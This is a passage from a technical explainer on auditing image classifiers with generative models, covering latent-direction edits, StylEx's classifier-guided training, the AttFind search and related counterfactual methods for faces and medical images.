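$$n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\,n_2$$

In a two-dimensional latent space, for example, the direction for hair length might be $n_1 = (1, 0)$ and the direction for masculinity $n_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, so moving a face one unit along $n_1$ also moves it 0.6 units along the masculinity scale. Subtracting $0.6\,n_2 = (0.36, 0.48)$ from $n_1$ gives $(0.64, -0.48)$. The dot product of this new direction with $n_2$ is $0.64 \times 0.6 - 0.48 \times 0.8 = 0$, so moving along it changes hair length without changing masculinity.

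The new direction advances hair length by only 0.64, so to get the full unit the auditor has to stretch it to $(1, -0.75)$, which has length 1.25. With an overlap of 0.95, the required length would be about 3.2. The more strongly two attributes are correlated in the training data, the longer the edit must be to separate them, and long edits are the most likely to spoil the face.

The auditor can hold several attributes fixed by subtracting from the edit direction its projection onto the space spanned by their directions. Shen and colleagues added glasses this way while keeping age and gender steady. The later paper *InterFaceGAN* (2020) notes that the subtraction cannot isolate an attribute that shares its subspace with another, but says this should be rare in a high-dimensional space.

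In W, the age direction added glasses to older faces even though it was almost at right angles to the direction for glasses. There was almost no overlap to subtract, so Shen and colleagues concluded that the correction does not work in W. Balakrishnan and colleagues did use it in W, which they call "style space", and it removed the visible link between short hair and masculinity. However, lengthening a man's hair still sometimes gave him a beard. An edit can therefore change other attributes even when the fitted directions have no overlap, so someone has to check the images.

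Denton and colleagues tried to prevent the tilt before fitting by choosing examples so that smiling faces were equally common with and without each attribute, as were faces labelled male. Some entanglement remained here too, and the makeup edit sometimes added or removed a beard.

### Building a transect

Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted to vary several attributes at once, for example to compare the same face with light or dark skin and short or longer hair. They call the resulting grid of matched synthetic faces a transect.

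The procedure starts from a random latent vector and moves it to a point that is neutral for every attribute in the grid, which means a point on all of their hyperplanes at once. If hyperplane $k$ has unit normal $n_k$ and offset $b_k$, the nearest point on it is

$$z - (n_k^\top z + b_k)\,n_k$$

Moving the point onto the second hyperplane generally takes it slightly off the first, so the procedure cycles through the hyperplanes until the point settles. This took fewer than 50 rounds, and would take only one if the hyperplanes were at right angles. The procedure changes only what it must to reach the neutral point $z_0$, so the rest of the face stays random.

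From there the procedure steps out over the grid. If $v_k$ is the orthogonalised direction for attribute $k$, and $c_k$ the chosen distance from its hyperplane, each image is

$$G\left(z_0 + \sum_k c_k \frac{v_k}{v_k^\top n_k}\right)$$

The division lengthens each step so that the face ends up exactly $c_k$ from the hyperplane. In the example above, it changed $(0.64, -0.48)$ to $(1, -0.75)$.

The team built 1,000 transects with two levels each of skin colour, hair length and gender, for a total of 8,000 images. They chose how far to move in latent space by trial and error and used the same distances for every face, but the same distance does not change every face by the same visible amount. In one transect, raters saw a man in an image meant to show a woman.

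Human ratings therefore replace the intended values. Five people rated each image for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake it looked. Including those for the 5,000 images used to find the directions, the team collected 520,000 ratings in about ten hours. At 1.2 cents each, they cost roughly $6,200. Raters mostly agreed to within one step of the scale. The team then removed faces that looked fake or fell between categories, which left 5,713 images, and later removed children and teenagers, which left 5,335. The first round of removals alone must have left at least 286 of the 1,000 grids incomplete, so the final comparison relies partly on statistical adjustment as well as exact matching.

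### Adjusting for imperfect edits

The classifiers in this study predicted gender, which was also one of the edited attributes. A change in the score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, because the right answer may have changed too. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead measured error, defined as disagreement between the classifier and the human raters.

In a perfectly controlled experiment, they could subtract the average error on light-skinned faces from the average error on dark-skinned ones and call the difference the effect of skin colour. Since the edits have side effects, they fit a regression to all the rated attributes together:

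$$e^i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x^i_j + \epsilon^i$$

Here $e^i$ is the error on image $i$, $x^i_j$ is 1 if the image has attribute level $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon^i$ is noise. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much the error changes when attribute $j$ changes and the others stay fixed. Because the error lies between 0 and 1, they used the logistic version, in which $\beta_j$ is a change in the log odds of an error. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. By this analysis, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors, although an earlier comparison of real photographs had seemed to show otherwise.

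Balakrishnan and colleagues list three assumptions behind interpreting $\beta_j$ causally. The first is that a linear model fits reasonably well. The model did not fit well for age, whose effect differed between the sexes among children and older people, so they excluded children.

The researchers also needed ratings for every relevant attribute. After collecting their ratings, they noticed that editing an image of a dark-skinned man to show a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings. A gender classifier might use earrings as a cue and so do unusually well on those women. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression could not adjust for them.

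The third assumption is that the regression includes no attribute that $x_j$ influences, because such an attribute would absorb part of the effect. This conflicts with the advice to include everything. Makeup, for example, belongs in the regression if it is an accidental by-product of the gender edit, but if it is part of what makes a face look female, adjusting for it removes some of the effect the auditor wants to measure. Which reading is right depends on the auditor's question and cannot be determined from the data. The regression of Balakrishnan and colleagues includes makeup and facial hair, so its gender coefficient measures the effect that remains after adjusting for them.

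### Directions from text

Collecting half a million ratings for each new set of attributes is a lot of work. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets the auditor type the attribute instead. Its system, ZOOM, uses CLIP, a network that maps images and captions into one shared vector space, where an image lies close to text that describes it. Subtracting the vector for "a face" from the vector for "a face with eyeglasses" gives a text vector $\Delta t$ that represents glasses.

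The editing method *StyleCLIP* (2021) turns this vector into a direction in StyleSpace. It changes one style coordinate at a time and records how the picture's CLIP vector changes. It treats a coordinate as more relevant to the prompt the more this change points along $\Delta t$. It then drops the coordinates whose relevance is below a threshold and forms the direction from the rest.

ZOOM does not take a fixed step along the direction. For each image it searches, within limits and in both senses, for the edit strength that pushes the classifier furthest towards the opposite answer. Two penalties restrain the search. One keeps the overall structure of the picture, and the other keeps CLIP's judgement of the attribute that the classifier is supposed to predict, so that the search cannot fool a glasses classifier simply by removing the glasses. The sensitivity to attribute $a_i$ is

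$$h_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left|f(x) - f(\hat{x}_i)\right|$$

where $\hat{x}_i$ is the result of the search. The absolute value keeps rises and falls from cancelling, but it also means that $h_i$ does not show which way the attribute pushes the classifier. On a cat-or-dog classifier, vertical pupils and green eyes came out among the strongest attributes, which fits the slit pupils that StylEx found.

Luo and colleagues checked the method with positive controls, which are test cases whose right answer is known. They trained an age classifier on 10,000 young people with a fringe and 10,000 older people without one, plus only 100 young people without a fringe and 100 older people with one. ZOOM correctly ranked the fringe highest. When they repeated the audit with a generator that had learned 15 attributes from labels, the fringe again ranked highest, but the classifier appeared less sensitive to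 the other attributes. Luo and colleagues suggest that this generator separates attributes better. If so, some of the smaller sensitivities in the first audit came from edits that also changed other attributes.

Luo and colleagues' direct test of whether an edit changes only the intended attribute is weaker evidence. They edited 1,000 images along each attribute and found that mainly that attribute changed, but they measured the changes with CLIP, which they had also used to find the directions. If CLIP associates lipstick with women, as CelebA's lipstick classifier does, its scores may not show that the lipstick direction also makes faces more feminine. They acknowledge that they assume CLIP is unbiased.

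### Edits that follow a causal graph

Orthogonalisation tries to remove all links between attributes, including those that reflect how the world works. People's hair turns grey as they age, for example, so an edit that ages a face without changing its hair may produce an unusual person. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, argue that a valid counterfactual should include such consequences.

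The ImageCFGen method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes affect which. In one graph, youth affects grey hair, a receding hairline and glasses. ImageCFGen estimates the strength of each link from labelled data. Its generator takes the attribute values as inputs alongside the latent vector, so there is no need to find a latent direction for each attribute. To make a face older, the system first uses an encoder to infer the latent vector from the photograph and its attributes. It then switches "young" off, updates the hair, hairline and glasses according to the estimated links, and passes the latent vector and updated attributes to the generator.

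Dash and colleagues compare the edited picture with the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, rather than with the photograph itself, so that reconstruction errors do not count as effects of the edit. They measure bias as the probability that a decision flips from 0 to 1 minus the probability that it flips from 1 to 0, which is the same quantity as Denton's classification sensitivity. Their test of a classifier for "attractive" shows why the direction of the flips matters. Brightening the picture flipped 19.2% of decisions, about equally in both directions, for a bias of −0.001. Making the hair brown and the skin pale flipped 18.6%, but 94% of those flips were towards "attractive", for a bias of 0.164.

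An orthogonalised age edit tests whether the classifier responds to the remaining signs of age when hair colour stays fixed. A causal edit estimates how the classifier would treat the same person at another age, including the effect of age on hair colour. This estimate is often closer to what people mean by fairness, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the causal graph. Dash and colleagues assume that the graph is known and accurate, and they decline to edit gender because they see no graph for it that is free of social bias. The graph cannot be derived from the generator because, as Denton and colleagues point out, a latent space captures the fact that makeup and certain hairstyles go together, but not whether either causes the other.

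### Attributes missing from the list

Labels, example images, prompts and causal graphs are all ways of listing attributes, so they don't help with an attribute that nobody listed. Nobody could have added earrings to the ratings until Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed them in the pictures.

An experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests how much a list of attributes can leave out. They let ZOOM combine five attributes (fringe, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and pointy nose) to change an age classifier's decisions, and it succeeded on 62% of images. After they added beard, smiling and lipstick, it succeeded on 91%. Extra attributes give any search more freedom, so some rise was likely whatever they added. Still, an auditor who had stopped at five would not have measured how the classifier responds to beards, smiles or lipstick, and would have had no warning that anything was missing.

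Luo and colleagues count this among their method's main limitations, since users must know enough about the subject to suggest relevant attributes. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), first searches StyleSpace for edits that change the classifier's answer, with no attribute in mind, then uses CLIP to match the visible change to candidate words from a language model. AttFind, the search procedure in StylEx, also starts from the classifier's response, but it leaves the naming to people. If the candidate words don't include the right one, the method of Wang and colleagues can still produce a poor label, but the auditor can see what changed in the edited pictures.

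## Training a generator to preserve a classifier's output

If the generator can't draw a feature, no edit can show that the classifier relies on it. Suppose a classifier looks for small lesions in photographs of the retina. A lesion of 20 by 20 pixels covers about 0.15% of a 512 by 512 image, so a generator that never draws lesions can still produce convincing retinas, and ordinary GAN training penalizes the omission only slightly. An auditor could then try every style coordinate, see no lesion appear or disappear, and wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on lesions.

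*Explaining in Style* reports this problem with a classifier for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. When the StylEx team trained the generator without information from the classifier, its retinal images collapsed into a single class, "healthy".

Selecting attributes after training cannot recover features that the generator never learned to produce. *Concept-based reasoning in medical imaging* (2023) trains a StyleGAN2 on images from a camera capsule that travels through the gut, extracts 512 candidate concepts from W, and then selects those related to disease rather than anatomy or blur. This can work only if the generator has learned to produce ulcers and polyps. StylEx therefore uses classifier-guided training, in which the classifier's output shapes the generator from the start.

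### How StylEx redraws a photograph

StylEx trains an encoder $E$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ together. The classifier $C$ is already trained and does not change.

A photograph $x$ goes to both the encoder and the classifier. The encoder returns a latent vector $w = E(x)$, which replaces the vector that StyleGAN2's mapping network would normally make from random noise. The classifier returns its output $C(x)$. StylEx joins the two into one longer vector, the affine maps turn that vector into style values, and the generator uses them to draw a reconstruction:

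$$x' = G[E(x), C(x)]$$

The classifier then runs a second time, on $x'$. Training adjusts the encoder and generator to reduce the differences between the two images and between the two classifier outputs.

Some details became public only when other researchers tried to rebuild the system. van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, learned from the original team that the encoder has the same architecture as StyleGAN2's discriminator. They also found that the classifier's part of the joined vector is its logits. A small model they trained had a latent vector of 514 numbers, which fits 512 from the encoder plus one logit for each of two classes.

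### What each loss prevents

The encoder and generator learn by reducing a sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is the standard GAN loss, in which the generator and discriminator are trained against each other. In the logistic form that StyleGAN2 uses, the generator minimizes $\log(1 + e^{-d(x')})$, where $d(x')$ is the discriminator's raw score, which is high for images that look real. Without this term, the encoder and generator would tend to produce blurry images, because blurring keeps the reconstruction error low where they cannot place a detail exactly.

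Path regularisation, which StylEx takes over from StyleGAN2, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\lVert J_w^\top y \rVert_2 - a\right)^2\right]$$

The matrix $J_w$ contains how much each pixel changes when each latent number changes, $y$ is an image of random noise, and $a$ is a running average of the lengths $\lVert J_w^\top y \rVert_2$. The term encourages steps of equal length in latent space to change the image by similar amounts. Without it, the same step could barely alter one face and transform another, which would make edits hard to compare across photographs. The term applies to steps in the latent vector, so it doesn't directly guarantee similar changes for single style coordinates.

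The reconstruction loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert x' - x \rVert_1 + \text{LPIPS}(x, x') + \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert_1$$

Without the reconstruction terms, the generator could return a realistic picture of somebody else. The first term sums the absolute differences between pixels, which keeps colours and layout in place. The second, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares the features that a separate, pretrained network computes from the two images. It catches a loss of texture that pixel differences measure poorly. The last term passes the reconstruction back through the encoder and penalizes differences between the resulting latent vector and the original one. Otherwise, $w$ could hold information about the photograph that never reaches the reconstruction.

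None of these terms gives special weight to a lesion. The classifier loss does, if the classifier responds to lesions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\left[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\right] = \sum_k C_k(x') \log \frac{C_k(x')}{C_k(x)}$$

Here $C_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. If the classifier gives the original photograph a disease probability of 0.95 and the reconstruction 0.90, the loss is about 0.02. If the reconstruction lacks the lesion and the classifier gives it 0.05, the loss is about 2.65. The loss can therefore be large even when the reconstruction gets only a tiny share of the pixels wrong.

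Training the generator to reduce this loss requires backpropagating through the classifier to calculate how each pixel affects its output. An auditor who has the classifier's weights can do this directly. One who can only submit images to an online service and read the scores would have to train a copy of the classifier first, or estimate the effects by altering images and comparing their scores.

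Training applies the classifier loss only to reconstructions. Neither the discriminator nor the classifier receives images with one style coordinate deliberately changed. The loss therefore makes the generator more likely to be able to draw the lesion, but it does not ensure that one coordinate controls the lesion or that an edited image still looks real.

### Supplying the score and checking it

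StylEx uses the classifier's output twice. It conditions the generator by supplying $C(x)$ as an input, and it adds a classifier loss that penalizes differences between $C(x)$ and the classifier's output on the generated image. Without the loss, the generator could ignore $C(x)$. The generator could still learn to preserve the classifier's output from the loss alone, but all the necessary information would then have to pass through $w$.

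Conditioning also changes StyleSpace itself. The affine map for a layer now has one block of weights for $w$ and another for the classifier's output:

$$s = A_w w + A_c\,C(x) + b$$

Every style value therefore contains a contribution from $C(x)$, unless training sets the relevant weights to zero. *Explaining in Style* gives this as the reason to expect more coordinates that affect the decision. The classifier's output reaches the generator only through the style values, so any effect it has on the image must also appear in the values that an auditor later searches.

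When the auditor edits a single style coordinate, $w$ and $C(x)$ do not change. Changing $C(x)$ instead would shift many style values at once, and the result would resemble a morph from one class to the other.

The generator receives the classifier's output rather than the true label. If the classifier mistakes a healthy retina for a diseased one, the generator receives "diseased" and has to reconstruct the image so that the classifier repeats the mistake. The description of the medical version refers to images that the classifier labels correctly, but the loss rewards preserving the classifier's output whether or not it is correct.

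The separate contributions of conditioning and the classifier loss remain unclear. The unguided generator in the 2021 comparison lacked both, so the large improvements for retinas and leaves could come mainly from either one.

### The medical version and its cost

Matching the score is a fairly weak requirement, because a two-class classifier in effect returns one number. If the classifier responds to both lesions and darkness, the generator could omit a lesion and still match the score by darkening the image or adding a pattern too faint for people to notice. In the version of StylEx for medical images, Lang and colleagues describe a stricter match, in which the classifier's activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to its output) should also resemble those for the original photograph. A dark retina and a retina with a lesion may get the same score, but they would probably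 produce different activations.

Lang and colleagues' published formula is less strict than this description. It contains only the divergence between the classifier's outputs, $KL(C(x), C(G(E(x))))$, with no term for activations, so it is unclear how far the training prevented such substitutions.

The later loss also reverses the 2021 order of the two outputs, which changes the errors that training corrects most strongly. If the original photograph scores 0.99 and the reconstruction 0.50, so that a clear sign of disease is lost, the loss is about 1.61 in the 2021 order and 0.64 in the later one. The two values are swapped if the original scores 0.50 and the reconstruction 0.99, so the later loss more heavily penalizes a reconstruction that adds certainty the original did not support.

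Lang and colleagues weighted the reconstruction and classifier losses at 0.1 each, relative to the adversarial loss. For most tasks, they used a classifier with several outputs: one for the condition of interest and others for possible confounders, usually sex and whether the patient was over 60. The generator received all of these outputs and had to preserve them. This lets the researchers check whether an edit that raises the disease score also raises the score for being over 60. Having to match several outputs is also a somewhat stricter requirement than matching one.

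They trained at a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels for 500,000 steps, which took 8 days on four TPUv3 chips, Google's specialised processors for neural networks. An auditor who wants to examine a different classifier has to train the generator again, because it has adapted to the old one. The image collections ranged from 119,092 retinal photographs to 282,604 chest X-rays. StyleGAN2 does not always need so many images; He and Gori trained it on as few as 2,500 pictures of blood cells, though at 256 pixels and without a classifier.

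The computing needed for training has limited independent checks. The original team could not release its training code because it depended on internal Google software, and it published only one trained model, for perceived age. van de Geijn and colleagues rebuilt the network in another programming framework, loaded the published weights and recovered the same leading attributes. This confirms that they had understood the architecture, but measuring what guidance adds would require comparing the guided model with an unguided one. They also trained their own model on 32-pixel-wide images of handwritten 8s and 9s, which took about nine hours on one graphics processor. That model used a different adversarial loss, so it is not a strict test of the original method. A second replication with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, also had to reconstruct the missing training procedure, and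 trained new models on three datasets.

The subject of the images matters as much as the budget. Lang and colleagues found that StyleGAN works well on images taken under a standard protocol that fixes the position and background, such as chest X-rays, retinal photographs and close-ups of the eye. It can do poorly on ordinary clinical photographs of skin, where the background, camera angle, distance and lighting all vary. The classifier loss cannot fully make up for this, because a generator that redraws the whole scene badly gives the classifier images unlike those it was trained on.

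### DISCOVER and embryo images

DISCOVER, from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, applies the same principle with a different generator. It was first used to interpret a classifier that separates high-quality from low-quality embryos for in vitro fertilisation (IVF), where clinics have to decide which embryo to transfer. *DISentangled Counterfactual Visual interpretER (DISCOVER) generalizes to natural images* (Rotem and Zaritsky, 2024) describes a system with three modules and six losses.

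The first module is an adversarial autoencoder, which compresses an image into latent features and reconstructs it from them, with a perceptual loss to preserve the features people would notice. The second uses one loss to keep the classifier's score for the reconstructed image close to its score for the original, much like the classifier loss in StylEx. The third uses three losses to make the latent features uncorrelated and to tie a subset of them to the classifier. StylEx has no loss like these three and relies on the separation that tends to arise in StyleSpace on its own.

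After training, the researchers rank the features by how strongly each correlates with the classifier's score across many images. They then move one feature by three standard deviations, redraw the image and mark where it changed. Rotem, Gilboa and colleagues (2024) report that the embryo classifier's leading features matched known criteria for judging blastocysts (embryos about five days after fertilisation). These included properties that nobody had explicitly annotated. Agreement with embryologists' criteria is a useful positive control, but it gives less assurance about features the experts would not have recognised.

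In Rotem and Zaritsky's published test on a classifier of cats and dogs, the top three features changed the size of the nose, the muzzle and the length of the face. StylEx had found pupils, ears and mouths, but the lists need not agree, because the classifiers were different and Rotem and Zaritsky's images were greyscale and only 64 pixels wide. A slit pupil may occupy a pixel or two at that size, and their classifier could not depend on colour.

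Their classifier of male and female faces shows a limit of decorrelation. Its three leading features changed the cheeks and jawline, the eyebrows and hair, and the eyes. One feature changed both eyebrows and hair, so a feature can be uncorrelated with all the others and still combine two things that a person would name separately. Conversely, if large noses and large muzzles go together in real dogs, requiring uncorrelated features may divide them in an unnatural way.

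The ranking is also weaker evidence than a direct test, because a feature can correlate with the classifier's score when it tends to accompany something else that the classifier uses. StylEx avoids this mistake because it ranks coordinates by how much editing them changes the score.

### The argument for leaving the classifier out

In August 2026, He and Gori objected to guiding a generator with a classifier at all. If the classifier relies on a shortcut or gives poorly calibrated probabilities, the generator may make changes that reflect those faults instead of real differences between healthy and diseased tissue. Their method therefore uses two labelled groups of images to learn which parts are common and which are salient.

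To separate the common part from the salient part, the method trains two adversaries. One tries to identify an image's group from the common part, and the other tries to predict the salient part from the common part. The method is trained against both until they do badly. Much of its 93.9% success rate on brain scans depends on these adversaries. With only the basic reconstruction losses, exchanging the salient parts moved 53.5% of the scans into the intended group.

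This design is sensible for someone who wants to see what a tumour does to a brain scan, but an auditor wants to learn about the classifier. If the classifier raises its disease score whenever an X-ray is dark, the auditor needs a generator that can reproduce and vary the darkness. Removing the classifier's errors from the images would remove the behaviour the auditor is investigating.

Leaving the classifier out does not remove errors in the data. If a hospital's metal token appears mainly on the pneumonia X-rays, a method that contrasts the two groups is likely to treat the token as salient, whether or not a given classifier responds to it. The method would also miss a feature that the classifier responds to if that feature barely differs between the groups.

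He and Gori's own comparison shows that drawing disease realistically and finding what a classifier relies on are different aims. When the task was to add a tumour, their edits changed the classifier's decision in 95.3% of cases, with an average pixel change of 0.021. ACE, a diffusion method with classifier guidance, changed it in 97.7%, with an average pixel change of 0.003. He and Gori judge that the tumours drawn by the diffusion methods are often too small or in the wrong place. Such pictures illustrate disease poorly, but if a small, misplaced spot is enough to make a classifier report a tumour, its users should know. The smaller edits may instead work partly as adversarial examples, through changes that nobody can see, so the auditor still has to check that the visible spot is responsible.

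In their medical work, Lang and colleagues hoped to learn about patients as well as classifiers, so they looked for classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Their classifiers for smoking and for poor blood-sugar control reached only about 0.70. The attributes found for these two classifiers are therefore weaker evidence about the body, but the classifiers can still be audited, and an inaccurate classifier may need an audit more than an accurate one.

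Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, agree that an audit should expose such errors. In their view, the most useful counterfactual is an image close to the original that the classifier assigns to the other class, even if it is not the most realistic. They object to the generator because it is a second black box. When an edit changes the score, it can be hard to tell whether the edited image reflects the classifier's rule or the generator's biases.

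They therefore build the edited image without a generator. Given a brain scan that the classifier labels healthy, the program finds the most similar scan that the classifier labels diseased. It has already identified a small set of pixels in the diseased scan that is enough by itself to produce that label. It then places a rectangle at the corresponding position in the healthy scan and moves the pixel values inside it, step by step, towards the values from that set. If the label does not change within a distance limit, the program tries a larger rectangle. An optional last step smooths the edges.

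The procedure needs no extra training and gives the same result every time. Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that the classifiers had called negative, and report that the successful edits stayed closer to the originals than those made by generative methods. However, nothing keeps the altered patch within the range of images on which the classifier is reliable. Because the method changes pixel values inside a patch, it can show that a bright spot is enough to change a diagnosis, but it cannot widen the veins across a whole retina or enlarge a heart and redraw the lungs around it.

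## Searching the style coordinates for those that move the classifier

A trained StylEx generator has several thousand style coordinates, with no labels showing which ones affect the classifier's score. AttFind, the search procedure in *Explaining in Style*, tries changing each coordinate on many images and keeps the few that change the score most.

### How AttFind works

The search runs separately for each class. To find what pushes a cat-or-dog classifier towards "cat", the auditor collects images that the classifier labels "dog". For each image $x$, style coordinate $s$ and direction $d$ (up or down), the program shifts the coordinate by a fixed amount, generates the edited image $\tilde{x}$ and records the change in the logit of the target class $y$:

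$$\Delta[x,s,d] = C_y(\tilde{x}) - C_y(x)$$

The program averages these changes over all the images. If a coordinate raises the average logit in both directions, the program discards it. From the rest it picks the coordinate and direction with the largest average and adds them to its list. It then removes every image on which this edit raised the logit by more than a threshold $t$, on the grounds that the edit has explained those images. The next round repeats the selection with the images that remain. The search ends when the list reaches a chosen length $M$ or no images are left. (The published pseudocode joins these conditions wrongly and would keep running until both held.)

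AttFind drops a coordinate if moving it in either direction raises the cat logit. Such a change has often just damaged the picture, and a damaged image of a dog may look less like a dog. But the rule can also discard something the classifier uses. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier gives a higher abnormality score to films that are too dark and to films that are too bright. If the original film is well exposed, moving the exposure coordinate in either direction raises the score, so AttFind would drop that coordinate.

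Tracking one logit also has a drawback, because when a classifier has a separate logit for each of two classes, only the difference between them determines the probabilities. An edit that raised both logits by 2 would look influential in AttFind but leave the probability of "cat" unchanged. With more classes, another class's logit may rise further than the target's. *Explaining in Style* applies the search to a classifier of 200 bird species, and the top four attributes for Brewer's blackbird correspond to attributes in the dataset's taxonomy. That supports the choice of attributes, but a higher blackbird logit does not by itself mean that the decision moved towards blackbird.

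### Why the search removes images

Suppose an auditor has four images, wants two attributes and sets the threshold at 1. Three coordinates raise the logit by these amounts in their more effective direction:

| Coordinate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean, all images | Mean, images 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
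| C | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 0 |

Ranking by the overall mean picks A and C, which both affect images 1 and 2 and do nothing to the others. AttFind also picks A first, but then removes images 1 and 2 because A raised their logits by more than 1. On the two remaining images, B averages 2 and C averages 0, so AttFind picks B. B explains both images, and the search ends.

Leaving out C does no harm if A and C make the same visible change, such as narrowing the pupils, but it matters if they are different attributes that happen to affect the same pictures. With a classifier for low haemoglobin, A might make the eye look paler and C might thicken the eyeliner. The auditor would then see the medically plausible attribute and miss the eyeliner. An attribute's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it, and an auditor should also look at the plain ranking.

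The result depends on the threshold. At 3 or above, the program would remove no images after the first round, and the second pick would be C. At a very low threshold, a slight effect would be enough to remove an image. The program can remove an image even if the classifier's decision doesn't change, so the classifier may still label an "explained" dog as a dog. Averages from different rounds are not comparable. B scores 2.00 in the round that selects it and A scores 1.25 in its own, but A has the larger effect over all four images.

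### What the search costs

With 6,000 coordinates, two directions and 1,000 images, the program has to generate 12 million edited images and run the classifier on each. At 500 images a second, this would take almost seven hours. The published pseudocode measures every effect again in each round, so a search for ten attributes would take up to ten times as long. Repeating the measurements is unnecessary because each edit starts from the original image and its effect does not depend on the attributes already chosen. The program can store the 12 million changes in the classifier's output once and recompute only the averages in each round.

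In the replication by van de Geijn and colleagues, the search took about a minute per image on a model of 32-pixel pictures, so 1,000 images would have taken about 17 hours. They used 250 images to examine the published age model. Unlike the guided training, the search needs only the classifier's scores, so an auditor could run it on an online classifier whose weights are private, if the service allowed millions of queries.

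### Explaining a single photograph

An attribute with a large average effect may barely matter for a particular picture. *Explaining in Style* offers two ways to explain one photograph.

Independent selection changes one attribute at a time, ranks the attributes by their effect on a photograph's score and shows the top few edits. Across 250 faces, van de Geijn and colleagues found that the top attributes for the perceived-age classifier were skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses and hair colour. For one particular face, the top five were glasses, white hair, neck coverage, a receding hairline and shiny white hair. Skin pigmentation and eyebrow thickness were not in this top five. White hair appeared twice because Independent selection does not check whether two edits do nearly the same thing.

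Subset selection searches for a set of edits that together change the classifier's decision. It starts with the most effective edit, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining edit increases the effect most, until the decision flips. With ten attributes, this takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 trials, compared with 1,024 for testing every combination. It can miss two attributes that have an effect only in combination.

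*Explaining in Style* demonstrates Subset selection on a leaf that a classifier labelled sick. Three edits each changed the probability of "healthy" only a little, but together they flipped the decision. This can happen even if each edit adds the same amount to the logit. Suppose the leaf starts at a logit of −4, which is a probability of 0.02, and each edit adds 1.5. The probability rises to 0.08 after one edit, 0.27 after two and 0.62 after three. The last edit raises the probability most because the same change in logit has a larger effect on probabilities near 0.5.

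The selected subset of coordinates is enough to change the decision, but another subset might be too. Lang and colleagues intend their medical workflow for studying models and datasets, not for clinical use, because it may not consistently show why a model gave a particular output for a particular patient.

### The filter for medical images

For their medical classifiers, Lang and colleagues replaced the average change in logit with a count of the images each edit affected. Their generator had 5,952 style coordinates. They dropped the first 2,048, which belong to the first two layers, because changing them tended to alter the images coarsely and often unrealistically. They then moved each of the other 3,904 coordinates up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, 500 from each class, and counted the images whose predicted probability changed by more than 0.15.

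To pass the filter, a coordinate had to affect more than $X$% of the images in both classes, or more than $2X$% in at least one. $X$ was usually about 10, but the researchers adjusted it by hand for each classifier to leave about ten attributes. In addition, if increasing the coordinate raised the probability of one class, decreasing it had to raise the probability of the other.

The researchers aimed for about ten attributes per classifier, but only three to nine passed, for a total of 42 across eight classifiers. These numbers do not measure how many attributes a classifier relies on, because the researchers set $X$ with the length of the list in mind. Lowering $X$ far enough could produce a list even for a classifier that responded weakly to everything.

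Because the filter measures changes in probability, it also gives more weight to images the classifier is uncertain about. Changing the probability by 0.15 requires a logit shift of about 0.6 when it starts at 0.50, but about 2.9 when it starts at 0.99.

In a normal distribution, only about one value in 16,000 lies at least four standard deviations from the mean. Style values need not follow a normal distribution, but shifting a coordinate by four standard deviations must often take it into a range that was rare or absent in training. Such large shifts make faint attributes visible to a human reviewer and show that the classifier can respond to an attribute, but the variation found among real patients may affect its score much less. The test for consistent directions removes some unrealistic edits, but an unrealistic edit can still pass if it moves the score consistently.

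Unlike AttFind, the filter does not remove images as it goes, so several coordinates with almost the same effect can pass. The filter therefore keeps C in the example above, but its list contains repetitions. One expert in each field reviewed the attributes that passed and chose which ones a panel would discuss, partly to avoid duplicates.

### What search and training each contribute

*Explaining in Style* compares three setups to measure how much the search and the training each contribute. In each setup, the researchers changed up to ten top attributes on 1,000 random images and counted how often the classifier's decision flipped.

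| Classifier | Unguided generator, Wu's ranking | Unguided generator, AttFind | Guided generator, AttFind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal swelling | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick/healthy leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats/dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

Wu's ranking picks the style coordinates whose values differ most between the classes, whether or not the classifier responds to them. Replacing it with AttFind raised the flip rate by 76 percentage points for age and 44 for leaves. Wu and colleagues designed their ranking to find controls for known attributes, not to explain classifiers, so it is a weak baseline here. The table has no results for a plain ranking by average effect, which would have shown whether removing images already explained helps.

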